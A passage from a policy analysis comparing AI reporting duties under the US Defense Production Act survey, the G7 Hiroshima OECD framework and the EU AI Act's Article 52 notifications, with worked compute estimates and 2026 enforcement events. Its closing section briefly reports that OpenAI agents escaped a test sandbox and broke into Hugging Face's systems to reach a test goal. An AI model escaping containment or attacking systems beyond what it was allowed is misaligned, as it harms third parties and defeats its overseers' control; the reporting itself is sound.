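She thinks the act can still be useful for AI. She argues that a new order could require companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if it named specific foreign threats and tied each measure to a concrete defence need. She would even let the president require developers to evaluate and train models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defence networks, which is a heavier safety duty than anything in Biden's reporting scheme. She therefore objects more to the reasons for asking and the breadth of the questions than to the subject of safety.

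Members of Congress and the trade groups CCIA and SIIA had already raised narrower objections about how test results relate to defence production and how much information BIS should hold.

### The government's answer

In its September 2024 proposal, BIS answered by citing the needs of military suppliers, which could use AI models themselves or be targeted by enemies who had them. It also cited a finding in the act that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support national defence. With the information, the government could decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models or invest in defences against them.

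The argument is stronger for facts about compute than for test results. Officials need little else to learn how many American companies can build frontier models. Reliability is also a reasonable subject for an industrial survey. BIS had already studied counterfeit electronics in military equipment, where the concern was also whether a component would work when lives depended on it. But a defence contractor can ask for test results when it buys a model, so it is less obvious why every developer should send them to BIS in advance.

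Preparing for hostile use is probably the best policy reason to collect red-team results and the hardest to justify under section 705. A finding that a model helps with biological weapons concerns a danger to the country, whereas the act refers to studies of US industry's ability to support the country's defence. BIS tried to connect the two by saying that the findings would guide investment in the defence industry. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since American companies sell the software that defends against them, but less so for self-replication.

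Independent opinion was similarly divided, and nobody tested the question in court. Bullock thought that section 705 allowed regular reports, but that the open-ended list of questions gave BIS very broad powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (August 2026) observed that a president may need extensive information from private companies to use the act effectively, but it did not discuss AI reports. A court would probably have accepted the notices of runs and clusters, and perhaps the questions about security, but the "other information" topic would have been much harder to defend.

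### Compelled speech

A company could also have argued that the rule violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Mehra does not make this argument, and it is difficult to make against a duty to report facts about compute. Companies routinely give the government business figures in tax returns and securities filings, and reporting a total number of operations does not require a company to express an opinion.

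The argument is somewhat stronger when a government asks a company to judge its own product. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make online companies write reports on how their services might harm children. The reports went to the state, not the public, but the court still objected that the law required companies to give opinions on contested questions of harm.

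Biden's order was quite different from the California law. It called for the results of tests that companies had already run and a description of what they had done, but did not ask them to declare a model safe or dangerous. BIS would have come closer to the California law if it had used the "other information" topic to ask companies which "risks" concerned national security. It could have reduced the legal danger by asking only for existing records.

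### The complaint that the rule asked too little

The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, argued that BIS should ask for more information. Chaudhry, writing for the institute, welcomed the rule but argued that a quarterly snapshot would be of limited use to officials who did not know a company's existing practices. He wanted the first report to cover all relevant activities and safety measures up to that date, and later quarterly reports to cover any changes.

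Chaudhry also doubted that officials could interpret a red-team result without knowing the tester's background. A chemist's failure to get dangerous help from a model is better evidence of safety than a novice's, because the chemist knows what to ask and can recognise a useful answer. He therefore proposed that companies submit an anonymous profile of each tester, listing their field, years of experience, previous red-team work, certifications, type of employer and any conflict of interest, such as standing to gain from the model's release.

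His most demanding proposal was for the raw data, including the inputs, the outputs and any results that testers had discarded as anomalies. Companies tend to report averages, which can conceal rare but serious failures. Suppose that testers make the same dangerous request 1,000 times and get a useful answer twice. The average success rate is only 0.2%. But if each attempt is independent, somebody who also tries 1,000 times has a

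1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 86%

chance of getting at least one useful answer. An official who saw only the average might dismiss the risk. Where a company could not share the raw data, Chaudhry would have accepted the range and distribution of the results.

These requests are a sensible way to understand a test, but they would have made the legal problem worse. BIS would have held records on individual testers and large files of model output, and needed specialists to read them. That would have made it look more like a safety regulator and less like an office that surveys industry.

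### Checking a number and reading a test

Chaudhry's hardware proposals show why facts about compute are easier to check. He asked BIS to create a registry of large groups of advanced chips, listing the individual processors, and to have developers state which hardware they used for each run. Chipmakers would report large sales, and data centres would report the type and number of their chips. BIS could then compare the reports from the developer, the chipmaker and the cloud company. Later, functions built into the chips might confirm their location and record their use, giving officials a further check that relied less on company reports.

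Take a developer that reports a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. The cloud company's records show that it used a cluster with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would have performed

0.4 × 10^20 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10^26 operations.

If the developer's figure is right, utilisation was only about 15%. Long breakdowns or other work on the same chips could explain this, and electricity records would help to test that explanation. The official doesn't need to see the model or understand how it works.

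Officials cannot confirm a red-team result with a similar calculation. If a developer reports that its model gave no meaningful help with a biological weapon, an official would have to repeat the test or find an expert to judge how well the testers did it. Neither the order nor the proposed rule gave BIS a copy of the model. A low score could mean that the model is harmless, that the testers were unskilled, or that safeguards blocked answers that someone who stole the weights could still obtain.

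With a positive result, the test transcript can itself be dangerous, because it may contain working instructions for an attack or a method of getting past a model's safeguards. A leaked compute figure might embarrass a developer or help its competitors, but it would not help anyone make a pathogen. Summaries reduce this danger, and California later required developers to file summaries of some risk assessments. But a summary leaves out much of what Chaudhry thought an official needed to judge the test.

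Because of these differences, a regulator with a small staff can use compute facts straight away to look for missing reports and decide which developers to question. To use safety facts well, it needs experts, secure storage and probably access to the models. The proposed rule included a request for safety facts but did not specify who at BIS would read them.

### The act after the order

Section 705 outlasted Biden's order, but it was due to expire with most of the Defense Production Act on September 30, 2025. It is not among the four provisions that the Congressional Research Service lists as having no expiration date. Congress did not extend the act in time, and it lapsed in October and November, until a law extended it to January 30, 2026. If BIS had finished its rule, the notices due on October 15, 2025 would have fallen within the lapse, and a company could have argued that it no longer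 had to send one.

In December 2025, the annual defence authorisation act moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Neither extension settled the argument about what the information power was for.

A House bill did address that power. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would renew the law until 2031, and the House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026. The text from the U.S. Congress would make these changes to section 705:

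- It would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion", so that the president could require only information "necessary" to enforce or administer the act.
- For industry studies, it would replace the authority to obtain information "in order to" perform them with authority over information "essential to" them.
- It would raise the maximum fines for refusing to answer and for unlawfully disclosing an answer from $10,000 to $100,000.
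- It would bar the use of the section to obtain sensitive personal information.

Another clause would send lawsuits about the act only to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

Mehra accepted the deleted words as a grant of broad discretion. Without them, BIS could still argue that it needed to know how many companies could train a frontier model. It would have a harder time showing that every red-team result was essential to a study of industry, and it could barely defend the open-ended topic. Detailed profiles of testers might also violate the ban on personal information, even without names, if officials could work out who the testers were.

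Other parts of the bill would help a future administration that wanted AI reports. The bill would add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would bring tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons closer to the act's purposes. It would also set up a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies affect activities essential to national defence, and the subcommittee would have to consider AI.

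The Congressional Research Service found no matching Senate bill as of August 13. In June, Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) had proposed attaching the modernization act to the next defence authorisation bill. Hill's amendment of the same title (2026) proposed a simpler extension, changing only the expiry year from 2026 to 2031.

Congress then extended the act by ten weeks, from September 30 to December 11, 2026, through a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed the stopgap law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and Trump signed it in early September. At the end of October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would meet the December deadline with either a large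 year-end package or another round of temporary extensions.

Dislike of the Defense Production Act does not explain why the AI reports ended, since Trump's second administration used the act to support mineral production and natural gas. The Defense Department also relied on it to buy $400 million of shares in a rare earths company. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have turned it into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. BIS also went on surveying industry. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would question about 500 manufacturing organisations on what was holding back 3D printing for defence, including the cost and time of getting parts approved.

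## Voluntary reporting under the G7 Hiroshima Process since 2025

On October 30, 2023, the G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 the same day. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had started that May under Japan's presidency. The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

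At first, nobody could tell which companies followed the code. In March 2024 the G7's digital ministers committed to monitoring it and turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. That July the OECD (2024) announced a trial of a questionnaire. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* counts 20 organisations in 10 countries that answered it by early September. The OECD (2025) opened the finished version on February 7, 2025, 18 days after Trump revoked the US order, and invited companies to send their first reports by April 15.

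### The questionnaire

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Most of them concern what the previous section called safety facts.

| Section | What a company describes |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How it classifies risks, tests its models and learns of incidents |
| Risk management and security | How it acts on test results and protects model weights, personal data and copyright |
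| Transparency | What it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits, and about its training data |
| Governance and incidents | Who is responsible for AI risk, how it trains staff, how it records incidents |
| Content authentication | How users can tell that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content |
| Research and investment | What it spends or studies on safety, fairness and social effects |
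| Human and global interests | Its education programmes and projects for public benefit |

Some questions need only a one-word answer, such as "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" Others, such as "How does your organization protect privacy?", could be answered with a page of text or a link.

Neither version of the form has a question about training compute, the size of a company's clusters or its planned training runs. The closest items in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, introduced in 2026, are a box for companies that restrict physical access to their AI chips and another for those that study energy use or computational efficiency.

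The reporting framework has no compute threshold. Any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI may file a report if it is based in an eligible country, broadly an OECD member or a country that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, for example, has filed twice. Some countries that support the Hiroshima Process, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, did not qualify in the first round.

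The OECD publishes every report in full but does not check whether the answers are true. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. The OECD can remove a company from its page of participants for failing to report for more than a year, ignoring a request for further information, knowingly filing inaccurate information, or acting contrary to its report. An outsider would probably have to discover an inaccuracy before the OECD could act on it.

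The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that completing a report takes three to four hours. That is about a hundredth of the minimum of 333 hours a year that BIS's estimate implied for each company. The OECD's figure seems too low for the longer reports, some of which are dozens of pages long, because a company could write and approve one that quickly only if most of the text already existed.

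### Who filed and who did not

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States, and the rest from Canada, Germany, Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in April, and Amazon filed in October. Many of the other filers were telecommunications companies, IT firms and consultancies that were far from conducting a training run of 10^26 operations.

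Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral did not file. xAI's absence is particularly relevant to compute reporting because the company built Colossus 1, one of the first clusters likely to have met the US reporting threshold. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the questionnaire had filed.

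In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework, aimed especially at small and medium-sized companies. By the end of November the OECD had published 35 reports for the year. Ten were from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had produced no reports in 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again, and Google probably did too. The most notable newcomer was Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. Meta and xAI had still not filed.

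More than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral, pledged in May to use the new form. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a report on the 2026 list, and Amazon and Mistral were not among them. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had not reported again, although the rules call for a report at least every 12 months. Some of the missing reports may have been awaiting publication, since 31 of the year's 35 reports carry the same date, October 2.

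### How much the answers reveal

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses the first 20 reports. In its announcement of the findings, the OECD (2025) said that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, and that practices were more advanced at the larger technology companies. The companies wrote these reports themselves, and larger companies have more staff to do so, so part of the difference may be in how well they describe their practices.

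Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, noted that the answers varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured form. Bogen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reading 24 reports, surveying 110 people and interviewing some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two developers' testing could find a company policy in one report and tests of a single product in the other.

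The review also found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or other results, and they often did not distinguish measures already in use from those still planned. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave the least detail in their reports and referred readers to their own publications instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and one of the review's authors had joined Amazon's cloud division by the time it appeared. These ties perhaps make its criticism of large developers' reports more convincing.

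Most answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) are a sentence directing the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. Anthropic updates the Hub with each model release, so someone who follows the links a year later may find different text from what the company was reporting in April 2025. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has long prose answers that are easier to read and preserve, but hardly easier to check.

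Version 2.0 of the form should make some comparisons easier. It has 31 numbered questions, many with boxes to tick, and separate guidance for companies that train models, build applications or use them. It also has questions about AI agents and about the point at which a severe risk becomes unacceptable. Readers can now count how many developers bring in independent red-teamers and how many involve a government AI safety institute. However, these counts don't measure the quality of the testing, because a developer ticks the same box for a two-day exercise as for six months of work.

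Companies may resist going much further. According to Bogen and colleagues, University of Tokyo researchers met objections when they interviewed 11 participants and proposed scoring or ranking the reports. Companies with weak practices have a reason to prefer reports that can't be ranked.

### One developer's report beside a compute notice

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is fuller than Anthropic's and answers most questions directly. The table compares it with what OpenAI would have had to report to the US government under BIS's 2024 proposed rule, if its runs and clusters were above the thresholds.

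| Subject | OpenAI's voluntary report | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No figure for any model | Notice of every run above 10^26 operations |
| Clusters | No number, size or location | Notice of large clusters it acquired or planned to acquire |
| Planned runs | None mentioned | All those above the threshold in the next six months |
| Model weights | Access limited by role, monitoring, a team for insider threats | Answers to follow-up questions |
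| Safety tests | Methods and examples, with links to published results | Red-team results, in answer to follow-up questions |
| Readers | Anyone | BIS, in confidence |

OpenAI's report has nothing that would help an official on the first three subjects, which the questionnaire does not cover. Its most precise figures are about effort, such as the more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, who worked with the company before it released GPT-4o. These figures show that OpenAI took testing seriously, but a reader would have to open another document to learn what the testers found.

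The report contains more about governance than a compute notice would. OpenAI explains that a committee of its board oversees risk decisions and that some launches also went before a joint safety board with Microsoft. It commits to holding back models it rates "High" for dangerous capability, and to halting further development of those it rates "Critical", until safeguards are in place. This is more useful to a business choosing a supplier than a count of training operations would be, but it would not help an official find out whether a very large training run was about to start.

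### Voluntary or compulsory

The G7 framework has a large advantage over the confidential US survey of January 2024 because the OECD's reports are public. Within a year, independent researchers had read nearly all of them and published a list of their faults. Version 2.0 adopted some of the changes the researchers recommended, such as more structured questions and guidance for different kinds of company.

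The process is also international, so a French developer can file on the same form as an American or Japanese competitor. No single government can revoke the framework. The US developers filed their first reports less than three months after Trump took office, and most filed again in 2026. But the process still depends on political interest. The jump in French reports suggests that the country holding the G7 presidency can recruit many companies, and the United States is due to take over in 2027. Reporting would continue under a presidency that did nothing to promote it, but fewer companies might file.

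Because filing is voluntary, the framework also avoids the legal disputes over the Defense Production Act and compelled speech, but for the same reason it cannot replace a compulsory notice. A developer can plan, train and release a model between two annual reports, and publication can add further delay. Anthropic's second report is for the second quarter of 2026 but did not appear until October 2. Even a prompt report describes a company's general practices rather than giving notice of a specific training run.

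Leading developers, the companies that matter most to a regulator, can stay off the list of filers without explanation, while the list includes many small companies that no compute threshold would cover. A voluntary scheme tends to attract companies that are proud of their practices or want to look responsible, and officials probably have more to learn about the others. The only penalty, which is that a company can lose its listing for filing carelessly, makes this slightly worse because it doesn't affect companies that never file. Under a compulsory rule, failing to file would itself be an offence, provided that the authority could detect it.

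Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could strengthen the incentive by taking good reports into account when they buy AI services or fund projects. This could influence companies that sell to governments, as most large developers do. It would also make the lack of checks more serious, because a company could win a contract based on unverified claims.

### The case for a common format

Defenders can reply that the first reports are valuable mainly as practice. Bogen and colleagues argue that public reporting can help organisations agree on terms, definitions and evaluations, and may lead to shared standards. Participants also reported internal benefits from the process, according to the *Reporting Framework* of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A legislature that later wanted compulsory reports could reuse questions that companies already knew how to answer,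 which would lower compliance costs and the risk of contradictory national forms.

This is plausible for safety practices, but so far the influence seems to have run mostly in the other direction. Hersey found that companies said EU legislation had shaped their approach to AI governance, and version 2.0 lists the EU's code of practice among the standards a company can say it follows. The OECD also warns that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a developer that has reported to the OECD still has to file separately with the European Commission.

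There is no existing common format for reporting compute, nor even a shared rule on whether to count fine-tuning or a shared definition of a cluster. Companies could easily add the approximate training compute of their largest released model to their reports, since developers that notify the European Commission of a model already have to include an estimate. This would at least make the national thresholds easier to compare.

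The OECD publishes everything it receives and now tells companies to leave out confidential information, so no sensible company would use its report to disclose the date and size of its next large training run. Advance notice has to go to a recipient that can keep it confidential, and the voluntary model reviews that the US government arranged in 2026 are closer to that than anything the OECD operates.

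## The EU duty to notify, in force since August 2025

Since August 2, 2025, companies that offer the largest AI models in the European Union have had to notify the European Commission of them. The notice goes to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Companies do not have to publish the notice, so it can include information they would leave out of a public report to the OECD, such as the size of a training run that has not started yet.

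The duty also covers companies based outside the EU. The law firm Steptoe explains in its summary of the rules that a US or Chinese developer is a provider if it places a model on the EU market, for example by offering a download or access through a programming interface. A developer that trains a large model and keeps it for its own research may never have to submit a notification.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

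*Article 51* of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it is at least as capable as the leading models. Officials and companies could argue at length over whether a particular model has such capabilities, so the Act presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider that disagrees has to show otherwise.

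The Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, training data, capabilities and number of users. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, according to the Commission's FAQ on the Act. The Commission can therefore include a small but unusually dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. It can also change the threshold without a new law.

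Article 52 sets out the procedure for a model that meets the first condition:

1. The provider notifies the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will.
2. The notice includes the information needed to show that the condition is met. For compute, this is the estimate and the method behind it.
3. The provider may add arguments that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects them.
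4. The Commission ensures that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model once it learns that the model exists, but it does not have to. It could learn this from the developer's own publications, from outside estimates of training compute, or from employees using a whistleblower tool. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, August 2026) lists that tool as one of several channels. The scientific panel first met only shortly before that announcement, so it could hardly have alerted the Commission during the duty's first year.

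Steptoe puts the maximum fine for breaching a provider's obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million, compared with a maximum of $10,000 under the Defense Production Act, which backed the US survey. The Commission could not impose the EU fines until August 2, 2026, so a provider that notified late in the first year faced no immediate penalty. Steptoe still advised its clients to notify without undue delay, because it expected the AI Office to consider later whether they had made their best efforts from the start.

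### What a provider has to count

The Commission published its guidelines on July 18, 2025, about two weeks before the duty began. The guidelines drew on six reports by outside experts, including one on training compute thresholds, from a project the Commission ran between September 2024 and June 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

The guidelines also use compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model generally qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must then prepare documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The duty to notify begins at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much.

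The Commission counts more than pre-training, so a provider has to add up the compute from several stages. Suppose a provider plans the following for a dense model with 150 billion parameters.

| Activity | Calculation | FLOP counted |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 500 billion tokens of private training text with a 400-billion-parameter model | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (10^13) | 9.0 × 10^24 |
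| Reinforcement learning | Planned budget | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Safety tests and abandoned experiments | Not counted | 0 |
| Total | | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The factor in the first row is 2 instead of 6 because the larger model only generates text and isn't being trained. Pre-training stays below the threshold even with the synthetic data included. The provider has to notify because of the reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler would have left out of the count.

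The guidelines accept an error of 30%, which matters a good deal this close to the threshold. If the margin applies to the provider's estimate, only an estimate below

10^25 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

puts the model safely under the threshold. The provider in the example could in good faith have arrived at 9.3 × 10^24, since a true figure of 1.2 × 10^25 is within 30% of that, and concluded that it had nothing to notify. A provider that would rather avoid the safety duties has some reason to choose the method with the lower result. For the largest models the margin makes no difference, because they exceed the threshold several times over.

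### Companies that modify a model

Under the guidelines, a company that adapts another developer's model becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Steptoe reports that the guidelines treat it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. If it did, and the original was a model with systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission.

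For the largest Llama 3 model, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company could therefore use more compute than the EU threshold to modify this model and still not become its provider. If the original had used only 1.2 × 10^25, the limit would be 4 × 10^24, and a modifier could have to notify even if its own compute was well below the threshold. The limit depends on the original model's compute because the rule is meant to judge how far the modifier has made a different model. If the original developer has kept its figure secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

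Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than these amounts. If it adds about 1% to the original compute, as Heim and Koessler found, a company would have to do more than thirty times as much to become a provider. This spares the AI Office thousands of notices from businesses that have adjusted a model to their own documents. But someone could also remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning and not have to notify the office under the compute criterion, though the general test of a significant change in risk might still apply.

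### From the plan to the notice

A provider usually knows months ahead that a training run will cross the threshold. *Recital 112*, the Act's explanation of the rule as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that training takes considerable planning and that providers allocate compute in advance. Under the guidelines, providers should therefore estimate cumulative compute before starting a large training run and notify if the estimate meets the threshold.

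The table applies this to the model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The dates are invented, and the reinforcement learning uses 10^23 FLOP a day.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2 | The provider approves the plan, reserves the chips and estimates 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| March 16 | Last day for the notice |
| April 6 | Pre-training begins |
| June 28 | Pre-training ends; with the synthetic data, the total is 9.4 × 10^24 |
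| July 6 | Reinforcement learning begins |
| July 12 | The total passes 10^25 |
| July 26 | Last day for the notice if the provider could not have known earlier |
| July 31 | Training ends at 1.2 × 10^25 |
| September 1 | The provider releases the model in the EU |

The AI Office would learn of the run three weeks before it began and more than five months before release. If the duty had applied only once a model passed the threshold, the notice could have arrived 19 weeks later, when training was almost over.

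A provider could try to gain time by delaying the calculation. If it made its estimate on April 5, it could claim to have until April 19, when the run would be two weeks old. The claim would be weak, because a company that has reserved thousands of chips for three months must have some idea of how many operations they will perform. But the Act does not define when something "becomes known", and it could be hard to show what the company's managers knew in early March.

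The EU's two-week deadline works better for unplanned training runs than the quarterly schedule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024. Under the US proposal, a developer that decided on a run just after a filing date could have finished it before the next one. Under Article 52, the two weeks start whenever the provider learns that it will cross the threshold, so it cannot avoid notice by timing the run. The US proposal would have revealed more in another respect, because it covered every planned run above its threshold and also large computing clusters. The EU notice covers one model, and the provider does not have to repeat it each quarter.

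### What comes with the classification

Besides the duty to notify, the EU threshold triggers the Act's safety duties under Article 55, from testing to incident reports. The notice may take only an afternoon to prepare, but a provider that sends it in effect accepts all of these duties unless the Commission agrees that the model is an exception.

Under the US order, a developer had to report some confidential facts but could otherwise carry on as before. In the EU, a provider just above the threshold has much more to gain from staying out of the class, because it would avoid the safety duties as well as the form. It cannot lawfully do so by staying silent, since a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class whether or not its provider has notified. The Commission learns from the notice where the safety duties already apply, or soon will.

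Article 55 does not explain how to carry out a risk assessment. Providers can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission endorsed on August 1, 2025. A provider that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the law. One that does not sign must still give notice and meet all the safety duties, but has to show compliance another way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

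The code brings the AI Office far more information than Article 52 does. As Steptoe describes it, signatories whose models are in the systemic-risk class have to supply:

- a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company manages systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable;
- a Safety and Security Model Report on each model, which the company prepares before placing it on the market and then keeps current;
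- reports of serious incidents and of any steps taken to correct them, without undue delay.

Signatories also fill in a standard form on each model and give the AI Office the documentation when it asks. In the example above, officials would learn from the March notice that a large model was coming. In the model report, due by September 1, the company would describe what risks it had found and what it had done about them. Between the notice and the report, the AI Office might receive nothing about that model unless it asked or something went wrong.

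### Notices and the public list

The Commission has said very little in public about the notices themselves. For the start of enforcement, it posted a question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. According to the page, providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the AI Office has "received information" and held technical dialogues with providers since the previous year. Some of that information presumably came in formal notices, but the page does not give their number or identify the senders.

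The August 2026 announcement also gives no count of notices. It mentions a first list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, but no list of models with systemic risk and no designation. It is therefore uncertain how many notices the AI Office had received by December 2026, whether the Commission had published the list that Article 52 requires, and whether it had designated any model.

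There are some defensible reasons for delay in publishing the list. Article 52 sets no date for it. A notice can also arrive months before a model's release, and listing the model then would tell competitors it was coming. The Commission could avoid this by adding each model on the day of its release. Trade secrets might justify leaving out the compute figure, but they would hardly justify leaving out the name of a product already on sale.

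The list would also be incomplete at first, because providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A model released in July 2025 can stay off the list for two years, while a similar one released that September had to follow the new rules at once. Anyone who used the early list to identify dangerous models would miss some of the most widely used ones.

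A published EU list could serve the same purpose as the public search page that *AI Model Registries* proposes. A researcher who estimated that a model had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP could see that it was not on the list and alert the AI Office. As long as the notices remain confidential and the list is hard to find or does not exist, only officials can check for missing notices.

### The requests for information of August 2026

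The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent AI companies formal requests for information. In these letters, it asks a provider for documents or explanations to show that the provider complies with the Act. The requests can lead to an investigation, but they do not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

Accounts differ on when the Commission sent its first requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives August 24. A legal note on Mondaq gives August 29. The earlier date is almost certainly right for the first letters, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that the Commission had sent requests that week. The later date, a Saturday, may come from a LinkedIn post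 about enforcing the Act by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. She posted it that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

A Commission spokesman confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, places them in the United States, Europe and Asia. This figure could easily be mistaken for the number of companies with models above 10^25 FLOP, but most of the letters seem to have concerned something else. Euractiv and Mondaq both describe two sets of requests:

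| Subject | Recipients | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring after release |
| Copyright and training data | More than 30 companies | Compliance with copyright rules, missing summaries of training data |

The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal enquiries. The duty to publish a summary applies to general-purpose models far below the systemic-risk threshold, so the number of letters shows little about the duty to notify. It does show that many companies had neglected an easier duty that began on the same day.

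Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55. The AI Office had to know which companies were in that class to send them the right questions, and the notices probably helped. They would have helped most with lesser-known developers, since the AI Office already knew that OpenAI and Google trained very large models.

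The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. EU law distinguishes a simple request from one made by formal decision. Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model, or answering it misleadingly, is €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as for other breaches. The Commission can also demand access to a model and test it, order the provider to reduce a risk, or restrict the model's sale in the EU. BIS could require answers in the US, but section 705 did not let it keep a dangerous model off the market.

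According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on October 9 that the AI Office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. A notice under Article 52 does not contain this information, but a good model report under the code should contain much of it. Constantin also cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests because the AI Office found the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. If that is right, the AI Office still lacked important facts about two signatories of the code more than a year after the duties began.

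### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to achieve a goal in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI took responsibility the following week, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI übernimmt Verantwortung für KI-Hackerangriff*.

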